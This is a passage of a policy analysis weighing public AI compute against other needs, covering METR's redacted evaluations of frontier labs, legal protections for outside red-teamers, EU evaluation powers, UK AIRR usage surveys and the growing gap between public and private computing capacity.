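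METR's main reviews of 2026 also needed things that no fund could buy. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, checked Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

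| Review | What METR saw | Who decided what METR could publish | What the companies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning; private information on how it used and monitored AI | Each company approved the release of its own private information; none could veto the report | Some supporting details, often without a note |
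| Anthropic's claims about automated research, May | A private supplement, the questions from a staff survey, and answers by correspondence | Anthropic could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November | Training metrics, scores for unreleased models, forecasts, staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

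For the four-company report, METR first wrote a private report for each company and then agreed with that company on what could be made public. It sent all four a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

METR acknowledged that problems remained. A company could withdraw without the public finding out, until it had approved the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it did not note the removal of several details that supported its main claims. To stay on good terms with the companies, it also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very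 relevant. One reader commented below the summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. More computing power would not change this, because only a developer can grant access to its unreleased models and their hidden reasoning.

The May review shows how much an evaluator can learn without running anything. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and had written that none of them believed the model met the threshold for concern. In private correspondence, it told METR that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR objected and expected Anthropic to correct its report, so it published two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that took account of the expected changes. METR recommends reading the first.

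METR found that error through about seven weeks of reading and correspondence, but its own testing also mattered. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Public money could pay for such tests, at least once a model is on sale.

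Anthropic did not use its veto, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. A lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), still used the older terms. It drew only on the company's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic again removed nothing.

### More access, less public evidence

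The November assessment drew on much more. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR internal records and time with researchers who could explain them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of what it received, which includes the compute Anthropic used in each area of training and the company's forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to unreleased models. If so, METR's most detailed study of one company took hardly any computing power.

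METR could share its broadest conclusions freely. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence behind them, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

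An example from Brinsa shows why this matters. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version, it gave a central estimate of the speedup just under 2x and described a figure above 2x as plausible. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which someone with only the public report had less reason to suspect.

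The redactions may have been made in good faith. Records of how a company trains its models are useful to its rivals, and a review that helped those rivals move faster would add to the risk it was meant to assess. But this reason for withholding evidence from competitors applies much less to a public body that can keep it confidential.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full November report, and the company declined because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. Byrne replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), accepting that the company might have grounds not to publish the material but asking for a confidential copy by December 11. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper similarly suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz has backed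 her proposal. Britain's public supercomputers cannot help Byrne's committee, because the missing evidence consists of Anthropic's records.

An evaluator must also keep confidential information secure. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. A university department where students share offices and computers would have to change its habits considerably before a company trusted it with the same material. Evaluators also need staff. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older post, lists success in hiring and companies' willingness to give access among the factors that would determine how much auditing METR did.

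### The legal risk of testing without an invitation

Most researchers will never get an invitation like METR's. They can still test the public service through an ordinary account, but the account's contract may forbid them to bypass safeguards or collect outputs automatically. A thorough test can require both, so researchers may break the contract by running one.

*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists the legal risks outside researchers face. A company might sue them for breach of contract, for copyright infringement, or for bypassing the controls that hide parts of its system. Researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US computer-crime law. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted the act in a way that may protect some automated data collection, such as collection for research into discrimination,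 but NTIA notes that this and other cases have not fully reassured independent researchers.

A company can stop a study immediately, without suing, by closing the tester's account. The tester may then be unable to repeat the experiments behind a disputed result.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers make two commitments to people doing safety research in the public interest. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The legal commitment is not to sue them for work done in good faith, and the technical one is not to suspend their accounts for it. Researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue could still cut off their access to the model.

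A criminal can also claim to be doing research, so a safe harbour needs conditions, such as reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it and leaving other people's data alone. If the company judges whether a tester has met these conditions, it can shut out its critics. A university or the NAIRR could vet researchers instead, which would be a useful public service even if it came with no computing power.

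Copyright law has not provided the same protection. In October 2024, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt this kind of AI research from the law against breaking digital locks. The Office thought the main obstacles, such as suspended accounts, came from the companies' own terms, which an exemption would not change. In 2025 Longpre and others added standard flaw reports to their proposal, along with a system for sending them to every affected developer.

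Companies have since offered more access by invitation. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR "employee-like access". Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others. These arrangements give far deeper access than a safe harbour would, but only to those the company chooses.

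Bank supervision offers a firmer model. One organisation told NTIA that AI oversight could copy the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. METR's new position inside Anthropic looks similar, except that a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has come closest to giving a public body that kind of authority over AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its power under the AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's agreement. It may do so when the information it has requested does not show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

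The Commission can require access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer could not quietly withdraw halfway through, as the companies in METR's spring exercise could.

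But the power belongs to the Commission, and a university that doubts its findings has no right to repeat the evaluation. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the public may again receive conclusions without much of the evidence. NTIA points out that another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. The AI Act gives them no similar right, though the Digital Services Act shows that a legislature can create one.

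Experts with a legal right to examine a model may still lack the machines to run large tests, or people who know how to design them. Public compute is therefore more useful to evaluators in places with strong access rules.

### What users of the British machines report

Academics who study open-weight models do not need a company's permission, so compute is more likely to limit them. In November 2026, the British government published a baseline evaluation of the AIRR by the consultants London Economics. Salmon reported that 43 universities had run 414 projects on the machines. About two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. The vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access.

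These answers show that people at many universities applied to use the machines, got work done on them and thought the effort worthwhile. If most users had complained that the system was too difficult to use, the government would have had good reason to doubt its investment.

The survey answers cannot show how much the AIRR added, because that depends on what the same people would have done without it. Suppose that 40 users in 100 report an innovation. If 30 of them would have managed it on a university cluster or rented chips, the AIRR caused ten innovations. If only five would have, it caused 35. The survey answers would be the same in both cases. A comparison group of similar researchers who did not use the AIRR would help to distinguish them.

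The answers could also be biased in either direction. Users who hope for another award of free computing time have a reason to praise the machine, and satisfied users may be more likely to answer a survey. "Innovation" can mean anything from a new drug candidate to a slightly better program. But an early evaluation misses results that users have not yet finished, since a research project can take months and a product years. Two-fifths could therefore be too low as a count of eventual results and still too high as an estimate of what the AIRR caused.

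The machines had enough capacity for the demand in this period. This does not show that academics have enough computing power, because the number of applications also depends on what a programme offers and who has heard of it. A researcher who needs a million GPU-hours will not apply for 10,000, and one who expects a refusal may not apply at all. The evaluators had begun to see strain on capacity, especially from Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund that invests in start-ups and gives them compute.

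### The £6 return

A companion report on the economic value of Britain's AI compute gave a central estimate of £6 returned for every £1 of public spending. The estimate covers public investment in AI compute more broadly, not just the AIRR. Like the survey, it depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the money.

If the £6 included every benefit from projects that used public machines, and half of those benefits would have appeared anyway, the true return would be £3. The programme would only break even if users could have achieved five-sixths of the benefits without it. If the economists had already deducted benefits that would have appeared anyway, their estimate would depend on how they chose the size of that deduction. In either case, the spending could still pay for itself even if the estimate were badly wrong.

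A good return on compute would not show that compute was the scarcest resource. If £1 spent on computing time produces £6 and £1 spent on research engineers produces £8, the next pound should go to the engineers. To compare the two, the government would need to estimate the return on engineers by the same method.

### What academics say they lack

*"The Main Resource is the Human"*, CSET's 2023 survey of more than 400 AI researchers, is the best-known survey on this question, and it put talent ahead of compute. It is old by the standards of the field, and researchers now work on much larger models. The 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite describes a shortage of hardware, but it does not show that the same people had enough colleagues.

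Any survey of this kind is hard to interpret because researchers adapt their projects to the computing power they have. A researcher with four chips chooses questions that four chips can answer. Asked what limits her current project, she may truthfully say she needs another student, though she might have chosen a different project if she had access to 400 chips. A funder can learn from these answers what would help existing work, but much less about work that researchers never considered.

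Technopolis also surveyed British compute users for its 2026 study of demand. Almost half were using local or private clusters, and national facilities made up just under a third of academics' usage. Technopolis acknowledges that the way it invited people probably over-represents those who already use national machines, in which case the true share for national facilities would be lower.

Technopolis estimated that national programmes met about 15 per cent of Britain's demand for advanced compute, but this cannot mean 15 per cent of the GPU-hours Britain needs. It also put current demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in NVIDIA H100s. Supplying 15 per cent of even the lower figure would take more than half a million chips running without a break. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips and could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year, roughly a seventh of 1 per cent of the lower figure.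 The 15 per cent may instead describe the pattern of survey answers.

### Why a researcher might avoid a free supercomputer

Some academics seem not to use large computers that are available to them. *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources*, a plan from the British research infrastructure project SHAREing, describes AI researchers' uptake of shared platforms as surprisingly low. Anecdotally, they prefer to rent cloud computing or buy their own hardware, which is often less powerful and sits idle much of the time.

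The plan suggests that the way supercomputers work may be part of the reason. On her own machine, a researcher types a command and sees the result at once. On a shared supercomputer, she usually submits a script to a queue, and the system runs it when enough chips are free. A script with a typing error may wait three hours and then fail within a second. Five such errors would take 15 hours to find this way, but a researcher with an old graphics card in her own computer could fix them all in a morning.

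Training materials may make this worse. Chip and software companies often write tutorials for someone who has full control of a machine and shares it with no one, and the instructions don't work on a system with hundreds of users. Many AI researchers also prefer notebooks, documents that mix text with short pieces of code that run one at a time. Notebooks are hard to run automatically from a queue.

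SHAREing calls all of these reasons assumptions from the outside, and planned interviews and workshops to test them. It wanted to hear separately from people who train new models, adapt existing ones or only run them, since each group may have different problems. Its evidence of low uptake is also anecdotal, and the 414 university projects on the AIRR suggest that a machine built for AI can attract many users.

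If the suggestions are right, the remedies are cheap compared with a new supercomputer. An operator could set aside some chips for interactive work, divide them so that several people can test their programs at once, and offer notebooks on the main system. Staff could write guides for that particular machine. These changes might bring in people who need only 20 chips, though they wouldn't help a team that needs 1,000 for a month.

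### What links computing power to results

Studies of published papers, such as the citation counts by Chen and colleagues, have not settled whether computing power is what outsiders lack. Older work compares whole universities. In *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output* (2015), Apon, Ngo, Payne and Wilson found that having a supercomputer on site made American universities more efficient at producing research in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and evolutionary biology, but found no such effect in computer science.

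That result predates large language models, so it is weak evidence about AI research now, but it is still a reason not to assume that a supercomputer helps every field equally. Comparisons between universities are also hard to interpret, because a university that buys a supercomputer may already have more money and better-known staff. Its researchers might have published more even if it had spent the money on laboratories instead.

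### Evidence that would decide it

For evaluators, the simplest evidence would be a list of the tests they wanted to run but did not, noting whether they lacked money, staff, a company's consent or legal protection for each. A public funder could require this list from every tester it supports and publish the totals. More computing credits would be the right response if most of the tests were too expensive, but a government would do better to change the law if developers had refused most of them.

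An experiment could directly compare the value of money and access. A developer or a body such as Britain's AISI would train a model with ten hidden faults, known only to the organisers. Some teams would get ordinary access and a small budget. Others would get the same access with ten times the budget, and a third group would get the small budget plus the model's weights and training records. The number of faults each team found would show whether money or access helped more. The organisers would have to choose realistic faults, since faults that left obvious traces in the training data would favour the teams with records. The test would miss problems of company conduct, such as the miscounted survey answer at Anthropic.

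Real cases will also provide some evidence. If Byrne's committee receives the full METR report, its members can judge whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusions. The Commission's first evaluations will show what still hinders a tester who no longer needs permission.

For academics, Britain's Gateway scheme already provides the beginnings of a good experiment because it allocates some computing time by lottery. The winners and losers in a given draw should be alike on average before the award, so an evaluator could follow both groups for three years and count their papers, data sets and released models. The losers' results would show what happens without the award, which the AIRR's survey of users could not show.

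The groups would have to be fairly large. Suppose 40 per cent of winners and 30 per cent of losers finished what they had proposed. With 100 people in each group, the standard error on that 10-point difference would be nearly 7 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 400 in each, the standard error would fall to about 3.4 points. The lottery also covers only people who applied, so it provides no evidence about those put off by the form or the deadline.

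If the lottery's winners clearly did better than the losers, that would show only that compute helps. To find out whether compute is what academics lack most, a funder would also have to offer something else of equal value. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours is worth about $20,000 at $2 an hour, which would pay for roughly two months of a research engineer who costs $120,000 a year. The funder could give one group of projects the GPU-hours, another the engineer's time, and a third neither. With 400 projects in each group, the two kinds of help would cost about $16 million. That is more than half the NAIRR's latest annual appropriation, though nearly all of it would go to research that the programme might have supported anyway.

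## Whether public facilities can keep pace with private ones

A funder buying computing power still has to choose how much, and companies keep raising the standard for what counts as large. When Britain opened the AIRR in July 2025, the most powerful data centre that Epoch AI tracked had the computing power of about 300,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. By March 2026 the record was 690,000. Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that Isambard-AI still had about 5,448 chips, the same number as at its launch.

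### The gap in late 2026

The largest private data centre by computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns and shares with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, it has cost an estimated $35.8 billion so far. Its size relative to Isambard-AI depends on the unit of measurement. The power figure for Isambard-AI below assumes that each chip, together with its share of the server, uses one kilowatt.

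| Unit | Isambard-AI | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,448 | At least 440,000 | 81 |
| Power for computing hardware | About 5.4 megawatts | 946 megawatts | About 174 |
| 8-bit operations a second, at peak | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 204 |

Chip counts give the smallest ratio because the chips in Colossus 2 are newer, and each does about two and a half times as many operations a second. Counting chips also misses much of a company's growth. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of the AI chips it makes for Google than in the previous quarter, but the chips' combined computing power doubled, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That quarter's shipment had as much computing power as 367 Isambard-AIs.

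Power is the easiest of the three to estimate from outside, since satellite photographs show cooling equipment, but it is an imperfect guide to computing power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at 1,037 megawatts. Yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives New Carlisle about three-quarters of the computing power of Colossus 2. About a fifth of the time, the true power figure differs from Epoch AI's estimate by more than a factor of 1.4, which is enough to reorder the top three sites but makes little difference to a comparison with a machine that is 200 times smaller.

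Operations per second are the best of the three measures for comparing how much training a site can do, provided the operations are of the same kind. An 8-bit operation uses short, imprecise numbers, which are good enough for much language-model work. Many physics simulations need longer ones, so the ratio of 204 does not apply to them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, as the peak performance of one H100. Colossus 2 has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Isambard-AI's chips belong to the same generation as the H100, so each counts as roughly one.

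Even this unit can understate the private lead in running agents. How fast a chip produces text depends heavily on how fast it can read a model's weights from memory, and new chips also do this faster. In the year to mid-2026, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, but its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

Other public machines in Europe are larger than Britain's. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the type in Isambard-AI, so Colossus 2 is about 46 times as powerful as JUPITER. Alps, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus, has nearly 11,000, so Colossus 2 is about 100 times as powerful as Alps.

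Ai2 did not give the number of chips when it announced its new cluster. At Colossus 2's cost per chip, spending the whole $152 million award on hardware would buy about 1,900 chips, with the computing power of 4,700 H100s. The true number is probably lower because the award also pays for research. Ai2 describes the cluster as relying on sharing rather than raw scale. Even so, it would need to repeat its recent halving of training data nearly eight times to make up for a 200-fold difference in computing power, and companies can copy its methods from its papers.

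Comparing whole sites exaggerates how far behind public research is. Companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and three of them share Colossus 2. A fairer comparison would count only the chips companies give their researchers, but they rarely publish that number.

### The public share

The newest estimate of the public share of AI supercomputing, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), is 20 months old. It found that companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell below 20 per cent. The leading public machines improved 1.9-fold a year, but the leading private ones improved 2.7-fold. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew 1.8-fold a year in the public sector and 2.7-fold in the private sector. If the public share was 20 per cent in 2025 and those rates continued, it would be 10 per cent in 2027 and about 3 per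 cent in 2030.

The public share of all AI chips is almost certainly even lower than 20 per cent. That estimate covers only the clusters that researchers could identify, which make up 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a news brief citing Epoch's own documentation. Governments usually announce their supercomputers and companies often don't, so the sample probably overrepresents public machines.

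Sales figures support this. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A fifth of that would be 3 million, or 125 machines the size of JUPITER, and nowhere near that many exist. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. Governments share the remaining 29 per cent with SpaceXAI, most Chinese companies and all the smaller cloud providers.

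Not all public capacity is open to researchers, either. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* lists El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, as the largest known public AI supercomputer in May 2025. It had less than a quarter of the performance of the first Colossus. Its main purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons, so even less capacity is available for the uses Lambert listed.

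### A 20-fold plan in a market growing faster

In January 2025, the British government announced a plan to make the AIRR at least 20 times larger by 2030. This implies growth of about 1.8-fold a year over five years, the same rate at which public capacity had already been growing.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Five years at that rate would multiply quarterly sales by 98. That figure describes growth in a flow, the chips sold each quarter, while the AIRR's 20-fold figure describes growth in a stock, the machines it has at one time. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that the AIRR will fall to a fifth of its present relative size.

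A company's stock of chips can grow at a different rate from its purchases. Suppose a company buys 100 chips this year and 2.5 times as many each year after that. If its purchases have always grown at this rate, it now owns 167 chips and will own 98 times as many in five years. If it instead owns 500 because it bought heavily in the past, the same purchases will make its stock only 33 times as large. If its purchases stopped growing, its stock would still grow every year, at least until it retired its old chips.

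Estimates of the stock of computing capacity are therefore a better comparison for the AIRR. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's figure for the latest year is lower, at 2.6-fold. At that rate, the stock would grow 119-fold in five years. The conclusion drawn from sales is therefore roughly right, but only because the stock has lately grown at about the same rate as sales.

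Nobody knows whether that rate will last. The AIRR would keep pace with the world's stock if that stock grew 1.8-fold a year, and would catch up somewhat if it grew more slowly. Growth in quarterly sales has fallen from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Money could also limit growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by the five biggest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep accelerating their spending. Individual sites can also take longer than forecast. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 but now expects it to pass that level early in 2027.

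Britain might also have trouble meeting its own target. A 20-fold expansion from Isambard-AI would mean about 109,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. The UK government has committed an extra £1 billion to the expansion, or $1.3 billion at $1.30 to the pound. That is about $12,600 for each additional H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 for each, including buildings and power equipment. Cheaper chips may close much of that difference by 2030, and the AIRR may be able to use existing sites. The government could also report a 20-fold increase by counting less precise operations, which newer chips do very quickly, but researchers who need 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic would then get a smaller increase.

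### What one company's researchers use

Researchers at the largest companies now also use a great deal of AI in their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, the prices an outside customer would pay, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The NAIRR Task Force's plan would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, enough to give about 720 people the same amount of AI. The NAIRR's latest appropriation of $30 million would be enough for 50 people.

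The $2,400 is less alarming than it looks because it is based on list prices rather than OpenAI's own costs. OpenAI runs its models on computing power it has already arranged, and its prices to customers may include a profit. Its researchers also don't pay for what they use, so they can have an agent work on ideas that an academic with a budget would drop, and some of that use probably produces very little. A university group could use a cheaper open-weight model for many of the same jobs, so more people could share the money.

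Congress also never fully funded the Task Force's plan, which would have spent most of the money on resources shared by thousands of people. The Task Force finished its work before research agents were very useful, so it had no reason to budget for them.

The figure for OpenAI is changing too quickly to be a useful planning target. Fortune (2026) reported that the median was just over $600 a day in mid-August. At that rate, the Task Force's budget would have covered almost 2,900 people. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of researchers' use had been doubling about monthly. That growth can't continue for long, but two more doublings would cut the number of people the budget could cover from 720 to 180.

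The comparison does show that outsiders could fall behind in a new way, by being unable to afford AI agents. At $2 per GPU-hour, $2,400 would rent 50 chips for a day, whereas a typical academic paper uses about four. A British Gateway award, worth about $20,000 at that price, would last a median OpenAI researcher eight working days. If agents make researchers much more productive, academics who cannot afford them will do less research, even on questions that need no supercomputer. But anyone with the money can buy access to most of these agents immediately, so a government could narrow this gap with grants, without building anything.

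### Training a near-frontier model

How much this matters depends on the work. The table assumes, as before, that a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Its last column shows how long each job would take if Isambard-AI ran nothing else.

| Work | GPU-hours | Time on the whole of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| A final training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | 653 million | 13.7 years |
| The smallest training run that SB 53 covers | 69 million | 17 months |
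| A final training run the size of Apertus's | 4.4 million | 34 days |
| Two chips for a year, to study a 70-billion-parameter model | 17,500 | 3 hours |
| A course with 200 students who each use one chip for 12 hours | 2,400 | 26 minutes |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest figure for any model according to Our World in Data. Colossus 2 could do the same run in under four weeks. An AIRR 20 times the size of today's Isambard-AI would need about eight months, even with no other users. Trial runs would add to these times, and they can take several times as much computing as the final run.

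By the time the AIRR reached that size, the largest training runs would have grown too. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Three more years at that rate would make the largest run about 80 times bigger, and the expanded AIRR would then need more than 50 years to complete it. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no published or estimated figure for computation, so the largest run to date may be bigger than the largest on record.

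A country can nevertheless build models close to the frontier with much less computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models in Raschka's December comparison. Followers can copy proven methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. But those companies still have far more computing power than any public research programme. A sevenfold disadvantage may mean a lag of only a few months, but we cannot infer from this how long the lag would be with a 200-fold disadvantage.

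A public programme that wants to build models near the frontier will soon fail at that purpose if it falls behind. Even the 10,000-chip clusters proposed by the ATOM Project would each need more than seven years for one training run like GPT-6 Astra's. Such a programme would have to pool money from several countries or companies, or build smaller models instead. Public machines are already big enough for fully open models the size of Apertus.

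### Testing someone else's model

Because a closed model runs on the developer's machines, an outside tester can work without a comparable data centre. The tester does need enough money to use the model as heavily as a determined customer or criminal would. Testing a model thoroughly on long research tasks can cost about $90,000, which is a large sum for a university group but only about 0.3 per cent of the NAIRR's small appropriation.

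Testers can still fall behind when a regulator wants to know whether a model could speed up AI research inside the company that made it. The company's staff may use thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day, many of them on the same project. If one agent fails a task on a $90 budget, a tester could wrongly conclude that a well-funded team of agents would fail too. Budgets for some of these tests may therefore have to grow with the companies' own use of agents. An audit that matched one median researcher's use for a year would cost $600,000 for agents alone, about the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for a whole basic audit.

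Most tests need less computing power. Someone checking whether a model gives worse medical advice to poorer patients can send it the same 10,000 short questions this year and next. The test will be no harder to run next year, even if the developer's cluster has tripled in size.

### Studying the internals of a mid-sized model

Research on the internals of open-weight models needs few chips. A 70-billion-parameter model fits on two, so Isambard-AI could hold more than 2,700 copies at once, or about 200 copies of a trillion-parameter model. An experiment that traces how a particular model stores a fact takes the same amount of computing however many chips a company buys, and the result remains true of that model.

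Some studies run out of storage before processing power. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, saving all of them takes 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 petabytes for a billion tokens. A researcher who plans to search that data for patterns may need a large disk allocation more than another hundred chips.

Findings from this kind of work may become less relevant as companies build larger models. Researchers can check for this by repeating an experiment on models with 7 billion, 70 billion and several hundred billion parameters. If an effect stays the same or changes steadily with size, they have some reason to expect it in a still larger model. If it appears only in the largest model they can load, they have little idea what happens in larger ones. A public facility therefore has to buy enough new machines to run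 the largest open-weight models, but the computing power needed to run them grows much more slowly than the power needed to train them.

### Teaching

Students can learn most of the basics with one chip and a small model. The basics change slowly enough that a five-year-old machine is often adequate, so a public teaching facility can be hundreds of times smaller than a company's and still meet students' needs.

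Practice in managing a large training run and its failures is harder to provide. Eight groups that each used 256 chips for two days would need about 98,000 GPU-hours, or all of Isambard-AI for 18 hours. That is ten times as much as a Gateway award, but a tiny part of the machine's yearly capacity. Companies now train on far more than 256 chips, but many of the faults and repairs are similar, and a graduate who has dealt with them once can learn the rest on the job.

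The number of students and researchers may be a more serious problem for public facilities than the size of private ones. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, a study of NSF's shared computing systems done at the agency's request, found that the number of researchers who rely on them and the cost of hardware were both rising faster than public investment. If the AIRR's computing power grows 20-fold and it attracts 20 times as many users, each user will get no more than now. The study recommended concentrating on what students and researchers need most and cannot get from their own institutions. For teaching, that would mean providing the two days on 256 chips, since a university can usually give a student access to a single chip.

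## How soon each benefit arrives and how long it lasts

To compare public programmes, a funder needs to know how long each takes to set up, how long it then takes to produce something useful, and how long the result stays useful. A student who learns to rescue a failing training run may use the skill for 30 years, while a tester's report on a current model may be out of date within months.

### From a quick test to a basic discovery

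Outside testers have the tightest schedule because they have to report before a release to influence it. METR took about seven weeks to review Anthropic's claims about automated research, and gathered evidence for its November assessment over 11 weeks. A tester who first needed a British Gateway award would wait about another month. A test that finishes after the release can still lead the developer to add a filter or warn users, but it comes too late to stop a dangerous open-weight model from spreading.

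Test results also go out of date quickly. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and by November Moonshot had released the weights of a stronger successor. The July results still apply to the old model, but they may understate what the new one can do. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a model limited to one-hour tasks would be followed two years later by one that could complete eight-hour tasks.

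Knowledge of current techniques is most useful while officials are drafting a rule. A typical research project on large models takes about four months, so a committee that asks for a study in January could have it by May if a capable team already exists. Officials who receive a study after the vote have to wait for an amendment or a formal review to use it. California has made this wait shorter than usual by requiring yearly advice on the definitions in SB 53.

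Such knowledge may stay current for about two years. In November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that much of the original AI policy had assumed large models behind chat windows. He thought OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and Claude's new ability to operate a computer had already created stranger problems for regulators. Lessons about method can last longer. For example, the finding that text-matching filters miss reworded test questions is useful to officials as long as developers use such filters.

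Universities need much more time to train people. A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 will finish in 2031 or 2032, and before she starts, someone has to win the grant and recruit her. She may then work in the field for decades, though she will have to keep learning new techniques.

Open research can produce results quickly or very slowly. Ai2 won its award in 2025, started its cluster in May 2026 and had its first results within months. The Canadian programme on neural networks ran for eight years before its famous success. Nearly all language models still use the transformer nine years after its publication. But people remember these cases because they succeeded. Other research programmes have run for as long and found little, so eight years of research does not guarantee a discovery.

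In the table, E marks an entry based on dated cases, and J marks one based on judgement.

| Purpose | Set-up | First useful result after set-up | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing policy | A few months, using existing open models (J) | About 4 months (E) | About 2 years for techniques (J) |
| Independent testing | 1 to 2 years to hire staff and agree access (J) | 7 to 11 weeks (E) | About 4 months, until the next model (E) |
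| Outside research: one project | A month on an existing machine, about 2 years for a new one (E) | About 4 months (E) | 1 to 3 years (J) |
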